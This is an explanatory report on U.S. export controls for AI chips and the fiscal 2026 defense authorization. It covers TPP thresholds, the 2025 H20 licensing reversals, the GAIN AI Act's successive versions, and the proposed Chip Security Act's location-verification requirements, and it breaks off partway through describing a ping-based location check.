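# AI Chip Export Controls and China Technology Measures in the Fiscal 2026 U.S. Defense Authorization

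## AI chip export controls and the defense bill before September 2025

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets U.S. defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Members of Congress also attach measures on related subjects, which in 2025 included the sale of artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 ("the 2026 bill") that contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other adversaries. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, and the White House opposed the measure. The final law, which President Donald Trump signed on December 18, 2025, did not include it but placed new limits on American investment in Chinese technology.

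The executive branch had restricted chip exports to China since October 2022 without any new act of Congress. It changed its policy several times in the first eight months of 2025, and those changes are the immediate background to the bill.

### What AI chips do and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at the same time. Developers need this capacity to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for computer graphics. Data centers link thousands of them together.

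A chip's usefulness depends on how fast it does arithmetic, moves data in and out of memory, and exchanges data with the chips around it. Arithmetic speed typically limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A chip can therefore be poor at training but good at inference, as was the H20, the chip at the center of the 2025 decisions.

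Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the processors, which are then packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, and Huawei is the best-known Chinese one.

Nvidia releases chips in named generations. The Hopper generation includes the H100 of 2022 and the H200 of 2024, which has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory. It also includes the H20, a reduced version for the Chinese market. The Blackwell generation came next, with the B200 and later the B300 as its leading chips. The B30A was a proposed Blackwell chip for China with roughly half the performance and price of a B300.

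AI chips remain useful after a new generation arrives. The Institute for Progress found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. Developers had kept using earlier generations to train leading models for about four years on average. Disputes over selling China "last generation's" chips therefore concerned hardware that American companies were still using for their most demanding work.

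### How an export license works

An export license is permission from the Commerce Department to send a controlled product to a given buyer or country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets BIS change its rules without advance notice or public comment, a power it invoked in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

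Whether a sale needs a license depends on the chip, the destination and the parties. Advanced AI chips have their own entry on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalog of controlled products. BIS also asserts jurisdiction over foreign-made chips if their makers used American equipment, so a processor that TSMC fabricates in Taiwan can need an American license even if it never passes through the United States.

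The exporter applies for the license and, for an AI chip, must attach a purchase order, which can be conditional on approval, and declare the processing power of the goods. BIS and other reviewing agencies then approve or deny the application. BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on the purchase order, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile, a trade compliance site.

Officials decide license applications under a review policy that BIS has set in advance. Under a "presumption of denial," they normally reject an application but can still approve it. Under "case-by-case review," they weigh each application on its facts. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gave examples of likely decisions after the 2023 rules. BIS would probably deny a license to ship an H100 to China, or to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. It would probably approve the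 same chip for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. A German subsidiary of China's Tencent would get case-by-case review.

A license requirement formally allows exports with BIS approval rather than banning them. Its practical effect depends almost entirely on BIS's review policy, which the agency can tighten or relax without changing the list of controlled chips.

### Total processing performance

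BIS needs a single number to decide which chips count as advanced. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. The exact definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

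"MacTOPS" is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Doubling MacTOPS usually gives the rate on a chip's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length keeps a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting a different number format. If formats still give different results, the highest one counts.

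The main threshold is 4,800. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

The H100 is well above that line. Nvidia lists its peak rate at 8 bits as 3,958 trillion operations per second for the SXM version, the faster of two models. That figure assumes "sparsity," a technique that speeds up the work by skipping over zeros in the data. BIS counts only the rate without it, and an earlier H100 datasheet from Nvidia (2024) puts the rate without sparsity at half the advertised one. The calculation is then:

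3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. The slower PCIe model comes to 12,104, also far above the threshold.

The Institute for Progress describes the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, 15,832, and dividing that by a little under six puts the H20 below 3,000. This estimate is rough, but it is far enough below 4,800 that the imprecision does not matter.

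Blackwell chips have much higher TPP scores. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 36,000. The B300 and B30A figures are less certain. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China*, a hardware news item that draws on Reuters reporting, puts the B300 at 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and the B30A at half that. If those rates exclude sparsity, the two chips score about 60,000 and 30,000.

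| Chip | Generation | Peak rate (trillions per second) | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | about one-sixth of the H200 | below 3,000 | less than 1 |
| H100 | Hopper | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| B30A (proposed) | Blackwell | about 7,500 at 4 bits | about 30,000 | about 6 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 2,250 at 16 bits | 36,000 | 7.5 |
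| B300 | Blackwell | about 15,000 at 4 bits | about 60,000 | about 12.5 |

A chip with a TPP under 4,800 can still be controlled. Because a buyer could assemble many weaker chips into a powerful cluster, BIS has since 2023 also looked at "performance density," which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimeters. Density is a proxy for how modern a chip is. A data center chip needs a full license if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lighter procedure, with advance notice to BIS, applies to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The Institute for Progress writes that the H100 and H200 exceed the thresholds almost tenfold, probably because it uses the 1,600 figure; they exceed 4,800 only about threefold. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with all of these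 limits.

TPP does not measure memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100, and it remained competitive on price for some kinds of inference even though it was far slower at arithmetic.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. A year later, BIS stated in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. BIS reasoned that AI models trained on advanced chips could help in designing weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons.

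Nvidia responded by redesigning its products around the second condition. The A800 and H800 were versions of its A100 and H100 with a slower chip-to-chip link, 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). They were legal to sell in China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

BIS concluded that such chips offered nearly the same training capability as those it already controlled. On October 17, 2023, it dropped chip-to-chip speed as a criterion and added performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. Nvidia announced the H20 the following month.

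Critics have objected to this approach since the controls began. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American companies. BIS answered that it shared the concern about acting alone and was trying to keep the rules narrow. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that China already had a policy of pursuing technological self-reliance. China's semiconductor plan dates from 2014, eight years before the first chip controls, so the controls could not have started that effort, although they may have sped it up.

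### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 15, 2025. Its purpose was to keep China from obtaining computing power through third countries, and it did this by extending license requirements to most of the world. The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close partners could receive advanced chips without a license.
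- Most other countries needed licenses and faced caps on the total computing power each company could install there. Approved data centers could import under a general authorization.
- China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also used the rule to control the weights of certain advanced AI models for the first time. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

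The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who supports stronger controls, told senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that the administration had stopped enforcing the rule without formally replacing it. He thought there were good reasons to abandon it. But the rule had incorporated earlier restrictions on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, and by his account, those subsidiaries could buy Blackwell servers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore once enforcement stopped.

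### The H20 decisions of 2025

By then the administration had also restricted the H20, the most capable chip that Nvidia could still sell in China without a license. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license, and on April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to the company filing quoted by TipRanks, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its chip-to-chip bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials had decided that a chip below the TPP threshold could still be too useful to sell freely, and they controlled it by its bandwidth, which TPP does not measure.

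Nvidia first expected the restrictions to result in charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the eventual charge was $4.5 billion, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion of H20 products.

The administration reversed itself in July. Nvidia announced that it was again applying to sell the H20 and that the government had assured it that licenses would be granted. In August, BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on terms that gave the U.S. government 15 percent of the proceeds.

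It is less clear how firm those terms were. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), on August 27, chief financial officer Colette Kress said officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. Some Chinese customers had received licenses, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them, and it left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, citing unresolved geopolitical issues. Part of the difficulty came from China's internet regulator, which had raised security concerns about the chip in July. Kress also said Nvidia was still pressing for permission to sell Blackwell chips in China.

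The revenue share also raised legal questions. The Constitution bars the federal government from taxing exports, and the export control statute bars BIS from charging fees to consider or issue licenses. The Congressional Research Service said both provisions might apply, depending on how the arrangement worked in practice. Some former officials objected that the government was trading a national security decision for revenue or trade concessions. The United States had previously refused to negotiate export controls with China on such terms.

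The episode showed members of Congress who favored strict controls how little of the policy was fixed in law. Within about four months, the H20 had gone from needing no license, to being effectively blocked, to having the government's promise of approval, all without a vote in Congress. One option the Congressional Research Service listed for lawmakers was to write the BIS rules into statute so that pressure from industry or China could not easily undo them. The defense bill, then moving through both chambers, was an obvious vehicle for doing so.

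### How a defense bill becomes law

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for decades, and a measure unlikely to pass alone can become law as part of it. The Export Control Reform Act passed in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each draft a bill, and each chamber then amends and passes its own version. Voting separately on hundreds of proposed changes would take too long, so the committee chair can gather the agreed ones into a manager's amendment, a package the chamber can adopt without a recorded vote on each provision. The committees approved their fiscal 2026 drafts in July 2025, by 55–2 in the House and 26–1 in the Senate. The full House passed its version on September 10 by 231–196. In the Senate, Armed Services chair Roger Wicker offered a substitute for the whole text on September 4, and after further amendments the Senate passed the bill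 on October 9 by 77–20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026).

The House and Senate versions never match, and both chambers must approve identical text. Traditionally, a formal conference committee settles the differences, but for the 2026 bill, as in several recent years, the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final text instead. They can drop a provision that only one chamber passed, so inclusion in the Senate bill does not guarantee that a provision will become law. They released their text on December 8. The House approved it two days later by 312–112, and the Senate approved it without changes on December 17 by 77–20. At that stage, members had little chance of restoring a dropped provision, because any Senate change would have sent the whole bill back to the House a week before Christmas.

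## What the GAIN AI Act required of chip sellers

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act of 2025 would have written priority for American buyers into law and required chip sellers to certify that no American order was waiting. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the measure with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. It went through several versions between September and November 2025, and press accounts disagreed on basic points, including whether it restricted sales to American allies.

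### How the measure entered the Senate bill

On September 2, 2025, Banks and Warren filed the measure as amendment SA 3714 to the defense bill. The full text is in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The Senate never voted on the amendment, but the draft bill it released that same day already contained the measure. MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* announced this for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed the measure.

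That draft was the manager's amendment from Armed Services chair Roger Wicker. The chip provision began on page 80, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Wicker formally proposed the package on September 4, Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) reported. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, cosponsored it. The package filled more than 250 pages of the Congressional Record, so the chip provision was a small part of it.

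A week later, on September 11, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the third-ranking Senate Republican, endorsed Banks' measure, according to a National Review article excerpted in *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025).

On October 9, the Senate adopted Wicker's package by unanimous consent and then passed the defense bill 77–20. The vote is a poor measure of support for the chip provision, because senators were voting on the entire bill. LegiScan's *US SB2296* (2025) lists eight roll-call votes on amendments that day, none of which concerned chips. It also lists the GAIN AI Act among the titles in the passed bill.

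In September, Representatives John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, tried to attach a similar amendment to the House defense bill. It never reached a floor vote, according to *"America First" for AI Chips* by the law firm Baker Botts.

Congressional documents show that Banks filed the measure as an amendment in September and introduced a separate bill, S. 3150, on November 6. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reversed this order, describing the measure as a separate bill that later became an amendment.

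SA 3714 is the most detailed guide to the September terms. Published descriptions of the version in Wicker's package match it on most points but include one condition that SA 3714 lacked. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 3748 to Senate Bill 2296* (2025), a legislative tracker's record of the package, lists dozens of later changes to it, and none of their descriptions mention chips. The provision that passed in October was therefore probably the one in the September package.

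### The chips it covered

SA 3714 applied to any "advanced integrated circuit" and to any product containing one, such as a server. A chip counted as advanced if it met at least one of these tests:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 2,400, together with a performance density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600, together with a performance density of at least 3.2; or
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect (chip-to-chip) bandwidth of at least 1,100, or at least 1,700 for the two combined.

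BIS already used the performance figures to decide which chips needed advance notice before export. The bandwidth test went further, and its combined limit would catch some chips that stayed under both individual limits. For example, a chip with 1,300 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 500 of interconnect bandwidth would reach 1,800 and count as advanced.

The H20 was below the performance limits that SA 3714 adopted from BIS, so only the bandwidth test covered it. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), a report on the draft in Wicker's package, also identified the H20's high memory bandwidth as the reason it would need a license. The GAIN AI Act would have put a bandwidth limit like the one from April 2025 into statute, so officials could not have lifted it on their own.

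SA 3714 defined an advanced chip as an integrated circuit, "as defined" in BIS's control list entry for advanced chips, that met one of the tests. A seller could have argued that this limited the measure to chips already on the list. The more natural reading is that the phrase only explained what an integrated circuit is, since the bandwidth test would otherwise have added very little. The later bills removed the doubt by making the control list entry and the numerical tests alternatives.

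SA 3714 did not ban exports of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, although Tom's Hardware also reported that such chips would be "too powerful to be exported regardless of destination country." The figure appeared only in SA 3714's "sense of Congress," a statement of opinion that has no legal force. The statement said U.S. policy should be to deny licenses for the most powerful chips, "including such chips with a total processing power of 4,800 or above," and it named no destination, so the misreading is understandable. BIS could have cited the statement when denying a license, but SA 3714 did not require a denial on that ground. Moolenaar's September amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee, contained the same statement.

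### The destinations it covered

SA 3714 had one rule for who needed a license and a narrower rule for who had to put American buyers first. Much of the confusion about allies came from conflating the two rules.

The license rule would have covered almost the whole world. BIS would have had to require a license to export an advanced chip, reexport it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. The rule exempted countries on three lists in the export regulations, mainly allies and close partners such as Britain, Germany and Japan.

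The duty to put American buyers first applied only to sales to:

- countries under a "comprehensive United States arms embargo," such as China; and
- "countries of concern," which SA 3714 defined as countries that the Director of National Intelligence assesses to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country.

A chipmaker selling to a German company therefore needed no license under SA 3714. A sale to a Saudi company needed a license, because Saudi Arabia is on none of the three lists, but the seller had to offer the chips to Americans first only if the Director had made such an assessment. For a sale to a Chinese company, the seller had to get a license and offer the chips to Americans first.

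Tom's Hardware reported that American buyers would come before buyers in "allied nations like European countries or the U.K." The text of SA 3714 contradicts this, as do two accounts of the version in Wicker's package. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in a letter to Congress supporting the measure, and Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025), an article opposing it, both described the priority rule as applying to countries of concern.

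Supporters understated the bill's effect on partner countries. Banks said it "will not restrict chip exports to our allies," and Americans for Responsible Innovation claimed that it placed no restrictions on partners. That was accurate for the allies on the exempt lists, but other partners would have faced a license requirement set in statute. BIS already required licenses for many of these countries under its own rules, which it could relax whenever it chose. SA 3714's license requirement for non-exempt partners resembled the AI Diffusion Rule's, but without that rule's caps.

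The definition of the covered countries also had gaps. SA 3714 did not define a "comprehensive" arms embargo or require the Director of National Intelligence to publish the assessments, so a seller might not have known that a country was on the list until BIS rejected an application.

### What a seller had to certify

An applicant for a license to sell to one of these countries had to certify several things, chiefly that American buyers had received a right of first refusal, meaning the chance to buy the chips before the seller could export them. After deciding on the foreign sale, the seller had to publish a notice of its intent to sell, with the price, quantity and other terms. American buyers then had at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the seller had to give them priority over the foreign customer.

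The applicant also had to certify that it:

- had no current backlog of American requests for the chip or a "comparable" one;
- could not foresee that the export would create such a backlog or reduce production capacity for American buyers; and
- was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than it gave Americans.

The backlog condition was probably more demanding than the right of first refusal. If one American customer was still waiting for a comparable chip, the seller could not truthfully certify that it met the condition, even if no one had responded to the notice. This condition alone could block most sales to China when supply was tight. American buyers could get chips anyway if supply was not tight, and the notice would then mainly have helped those who had not yet placed an order.

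Accounts of Wicker's package include a further condition on competition abroad. Baker Botts, summarizing the bill that passed on October 9, described it as a certification that foreign entities would not use the chips to compete with U.S. persons outside those entities' home markets. Reason described it similarly in September. Tom's Hardware used the narrower word "undercut," which suggests competing on price. The difference could have been large in practice, because a Chinese cloud company with any customers in Southeast Asia competes there with American cloud companies, and a seller to such a company could hardly have certified the broader version. Neither SA 3714 nor the bills of October and November contained this condition.

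BIS had 90 days after enactment to issue regulations explaining how to comply. The agency had to create an online portal where sellers would post intended sales and American buyers would submit requests. It also had to set procedures for combining small requests to match a large offer, measures for judging backlogs and capacity, record-keeping duties, and penalties for false statements.

### When BIS had to deny a license

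SA 3714 provided that BIS "shall deny" any application for these countries that did not include the certification, and it gave neither BIS nor the president the power to waive this rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, described the rule as a "presumption of denial" in a September 5 letter (Semiconductor Industry Association (2025)). The rule was stricter than a presumption, which officials can override.

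Even if a certification was complete, BIS could refuse a license on national security grounds under its ordinary review policy. The measure therefore gave the administration no new reason to approve sales, and it barred approvals while American customers were waiting.

The act required BIS to deny an application only when the certification was missing. It was less clear about what BIS had to do if it believed a certification was false. BIS could presumably have used its ordinary discretion to reject the application, and the regulations were to set penalties for misrepresentation.

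### The revised bills of October and November

Banks announced a revised version on October 23, two weeks after the Senate passed the defense bill. It appears to be the text he introduced on November 6 as S. 3150, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). A draft posted by the Senate Banking Committee has the same wording as S. 3150 in its license rule and the opening of its certification rule. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, also described the revision as covering the same countries and products as S. 3150. It named Banks, Warren and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer as backers. By November 6, Cotton, Republican Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania and Democrat Chris Coons of Delaware had joined them, bringing the total to three Republicans and three Democrats.

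On October 31, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), as H.R. 5885. The two bills are mostly alike.

Both dropped the near-worldwide license rule and required a license only for buyers in countries of concern. They redefined those countries using the arms embargo and terrorism lists in the export regulations, plus Hong Kong and Macau. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* put the total at about two dozen countries. The new definition removed the uncertainty about what counted as a comprehensive embargo and no longer relied on intelligence assessments.

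The later bills also extended the rule to companies headquartered in those countries, or with a parent company there, wherever the chips were going. Under SA 3714, a seller shipping to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia would have needed a license but generally would not have had to offer the chips to Americans first. The later bills would have required both. This change addressed the purchases by overseas subsidiaries that Feith described to senators.

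The House and Senate bills broadened the definition of a covered chip to include everything already under BIS's entries for advanced chips and the computers containing them, any product "functionally equivalent or substantially similar," and any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. They kept the September tests, so the H20 was still covered because of its bandwidth. But they excluded chips not designed or marketed for data centers, whereas SA 3714 would have covered a gaming card that met one of its tests. BIS could add technical tests after 24 months under the House bill or 36 months under the Senate bill, but neither bill let it remove the ones in the statute.

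Several other changes in the Senate bill, S. 3150, addressed complaints the Semiconductor Industry Association had made in September. The association had warned that the normal production time for made-to-order chips might count as a backlog. S. 3150 counted a request only if the customer had documented it, for instance with a purchase order, and the seller could not fill it within standard commercial lead times. The association had also objected that one American buyer could halt an export indefinitely just by signaling interest. S. 3150 required the buyer to take "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days of asking. The House bill contained both changes.

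Only the Senate bill dealt with the association's concerns about confidentiality and transfers within a company. It stated that sellers did not have to publish customer names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices. It also exempted chips designed and manufactured exclusively for internal use from the certification requirement but not the license requirement.

Both bills added an exemption for "trusted" American companies, and here they loosened existing controls. Such a company could ship chips to countries that were not of concern without the licenses BIS then required, provided it kept ownership and control of the chips once they were running. To qualify, a company had to:

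- protect the chips against theft and diversion;
- keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States;
- have no more than 10 percent of its ownership held by entities based in countries of concern; and
- submit to annual audits or attest to its compliance.

The Senate bill added a preference for chips and components from factories that help revive American chipmaking. The exemptions in the two bills would most obviously have benefited American cloud companies building data centers abroad. However, the bills cited partly different sections of the export regulations, so the exemptions would not have lifted exactly the same license requirements.

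The table compares the versions. The column for Wicker's package draws on published descriptions, and the other columns draw mainly on the texts themselves.

| | Banks–Warren amendment (SA 3714), September 2 | Wicker's package, proposed September 4 and passed October 9 | October 23 revision and S. 3150, November 6 | House bill (H.R. 5885), October 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Performance or bandwidth tests | Similar tests, as reported | Control list entries, similar products, or performance or bandwidth tests | Same as S. 3150 |
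| Limited to data center chips | No | No limit reported | Yes | Yes |
| License needed for | Most countries, except listed allies and partners | Exports generally; press reports included allies | Buyers based in, or with a parent company in, countries of concern | Same as S. 3150 |
| Americans first for sales to | Embargoed countries and hosts of their military or intelligence facilities | Same | Same buyers as the license rule | Same buyers as the license rule |
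| Condition on competing abroad | No | Yes | No | No |
| Definition of backlog | None | None reported; industry called the term unclear | Documented orders late by commercial standards | Same as S. 3150 |
| Prices in public notice | Required | Required, according to industry | Not required | Left to BIS regulations |
| Exemption for trusted U.S. companies | No | None reported | Yes | Yes |

### One application, step by step

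Suppose a chipmaker wants to sell 10,000 covered chips to a cloud company in China. An American startup ordered 500 chips of the same model two months ago and has not received them.

Under SA 3714, the chipmaker needs a license because the chips are covered and China is under a U.S. arms embargo. Before applying, it must publish a notice stating the price and the quantity, 10,000 chips. The duty begins when the chipmaker reaches "the decision to enter into a transaction," but SA 3714 does not specify whether that means the start of negotiations, an internal approval or a signed contract. A careful seller would make the contract conditional on the outcome.

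American buyers now have 15 business days to respond. The startup asks for 500 chips. SA 3714 lets American buyers take a smaller quantity on otherwise identical terms, so the startup can buy them at the price offered to the Chinese company. If other American companies ask for the remaining 9,500, there are none left to export. If they ask for more, someone has to decide who gets the chips. SA 3714 left this to BIS's regulations. The later bills barred federal officials from choosing among American buyers, which seems to leave the choice to the seller.

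If no one else responds, 9,500 chips remain for the Chinese company, but the seller must still certify that it has no backlog. If the 500 chips fill the startup's earlier order, that order no longer counts as backlog. If the startup instead ignores the notice and keeps waiting for its original delivery, its order remains an unfilled American request. On a literal reading, that 500-chip order blocks the export of all 10,000 chips. SA 3714 set no minimum size for a backlog and did not require the customer to have paid or signed a contract.

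An unfilled order for a different chip could also block the export. If the startup is waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the export consists of H20s, the result depends on whether the two are "comparable," a word SA 3714 did not define. The chips differ greatly in performance, but S. 3150 described comparable chips as those with a "substantially similar production process, infrastructure, or supply," which concerns how chips are made rather than what they can do. TSMC makes the processors for both, so under that description the Blackwell order might well have blocked the H20 sale.

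SA 3714 also required the seller to certify that it "cannot foresee" the export causing a future backlog or reducing capacity for American buyers, with no time limit. If the same production line could serve either market, making 10,000 chips for China arguably reduces what is available to Americans. S. 3150 limited the certification to what the seller could "reasonably foresee" over the next 12 months from material information it had, including statements to investors. That standard is easier to apply, but a chipmaker that had told shareholders its products were sold out would still have struggled to make the certification.

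The chipmaker would have had to state that it was not offering the Chinese company a better price than American customers. SA 3714 did not address ordinary volume discounts, so BIS would have had to define in its regulations what counted as an advantage. If Wicker's package had become law, the seller would also have had to certify how its customer would use the chips outside China, even though sellers have little control over that use.

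SA 3714 required BIS to deny the license if the chipmaker could not make every certification when it applied. If it could, BIS would decide under its normal policy and might still deny the license. The certification described the chipmaker's position at that time, and SA 3714 did not require an update if another American order fell behind while BIS was deciding.

S. 3150 would have treated the startup's order differently. If the chip's standard lead time were six months, an order placed two months ago would not count as a backlog as long as the seller could still deliver on time. If the startup responded to the notice, it would have to take material steps toward the purchase within another 15 business days. A seller might wait about six weeks before it could set aside a request the buyer had not pursued. BIS would have had to define a material step and decide when a seller could proceed despite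 a request made in bad faith.

S. 3150 also required less in the seller's notice, allowing the chipmaker to withhold the price and contract terms. A startup could see that chips were for sale without knowing what the Chinese company had agreed to pay, so it would have had trouble judging whether it was getting equal treatment. SA 3714 expressly let Americans buy on the terms in the notice, and the House bill let them buy on the terms offered. S. 3150 had no equivalent wording, so the startup might have had to negotiate its own price.

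All three texts left a possible gap when a company other than the chipmaker applied for the license, because the applicant had to certify that it had no backlog of its own. A distributor or server maker that bought the 10,000 chips and applied to sell them to the Chinese company might have had no American orders waiting, even while the chipmaker had thousands. The conditions on future backlogs and production capacity might have prevented some of these sales, but a distributor often knows little about the chipmaker's production. BIS could have tried to address this through regulation.

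## Chip tracking and remote access: the other proposals of 2025

The GAIN AI Act set conditions for exporting a chip, while two other bills of 2025 dealt with what could happen afterward. The Chip Security Act would have required a way to detect whether exported AI chips had gone to forbidden destinations. The Remote Access Security Act would have let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of American chips over the internet. House members filed both as amendments to the fiscal 2026 defense authorization bill, but the House never voted on those amendments.

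### The smuggling problem

An export license names a buyer and a destination, but the buyer may resell the chips or may be a front for someone else. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the Chip Security Act in the House. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from his office, described smuggling networks and front companies that kept moving American chips despite the controls, with some of the chips powering state-controlled AI projects in China.

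A report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips helped prompt the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (2026). That use is weak evidence of smuggling by itself, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023. Criminal cases provide more direct evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill gained urgency in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

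Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate as S. 1705 on May 8, 2025. Huizenga introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, a week later with three other Republicans and four Democrats (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, House text, 2025).

### What the May 2025 text required

The Senate text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days from enactment to require location verification on covered chips before they could be exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware (the basic software built into a device), hardware or a physical safeguard, but it had to use techniques feasible on the date of enactment.

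S. 1705 covered the chips and computers in BIS's control list entries for advanced chips. It made no exception for allies, so a server going to Britain would have needed location verification just like one going to Saudi Arabia. The bill had no bandwidth test like the GAIN AI Act's, so it probably would not have covered the H20, which was below BIS's performance limits. Chips already abroad would have come under the requirement only if their owners sought to move them lawfully.

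The bill separately required license holders to report promptly to BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was not at the location in the application, had gone to a different user or had been the target of tampering. A seller that never checked on its chips would have had little to report. The bill also allowed, but did not require, Commerce to verify chips' ownership and location itself, keep a record of where each one was and who was using it, and make license holders supply the information.

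A second stage could have gone much further. Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would have had to assess whether to add other mechanisms, including "workload verification," or checking what kind of computation a chip is doing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include slowing or disabling them remotely. Commerce would then have had two years to require any mechanism it judged appropriate.

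S. 1705 also offered exporters a possible benefit. It called for Commerce to report annually, starting two years after enactment, on new mechanisms and to recommend any loosening of export controls for chips with approved mechanisms. According to the bill's statement of purpose, better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries.

### How a location check works

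S. 1705 left the technique to Commerce. Later drafts named one option, "ping-based location verification" through a trusted "landmark server," meaning a server whose position is known. A ping is a short message that asks for a reply. The drafts did not specify a procedure, but a secure version would work roughly as follows:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
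3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.

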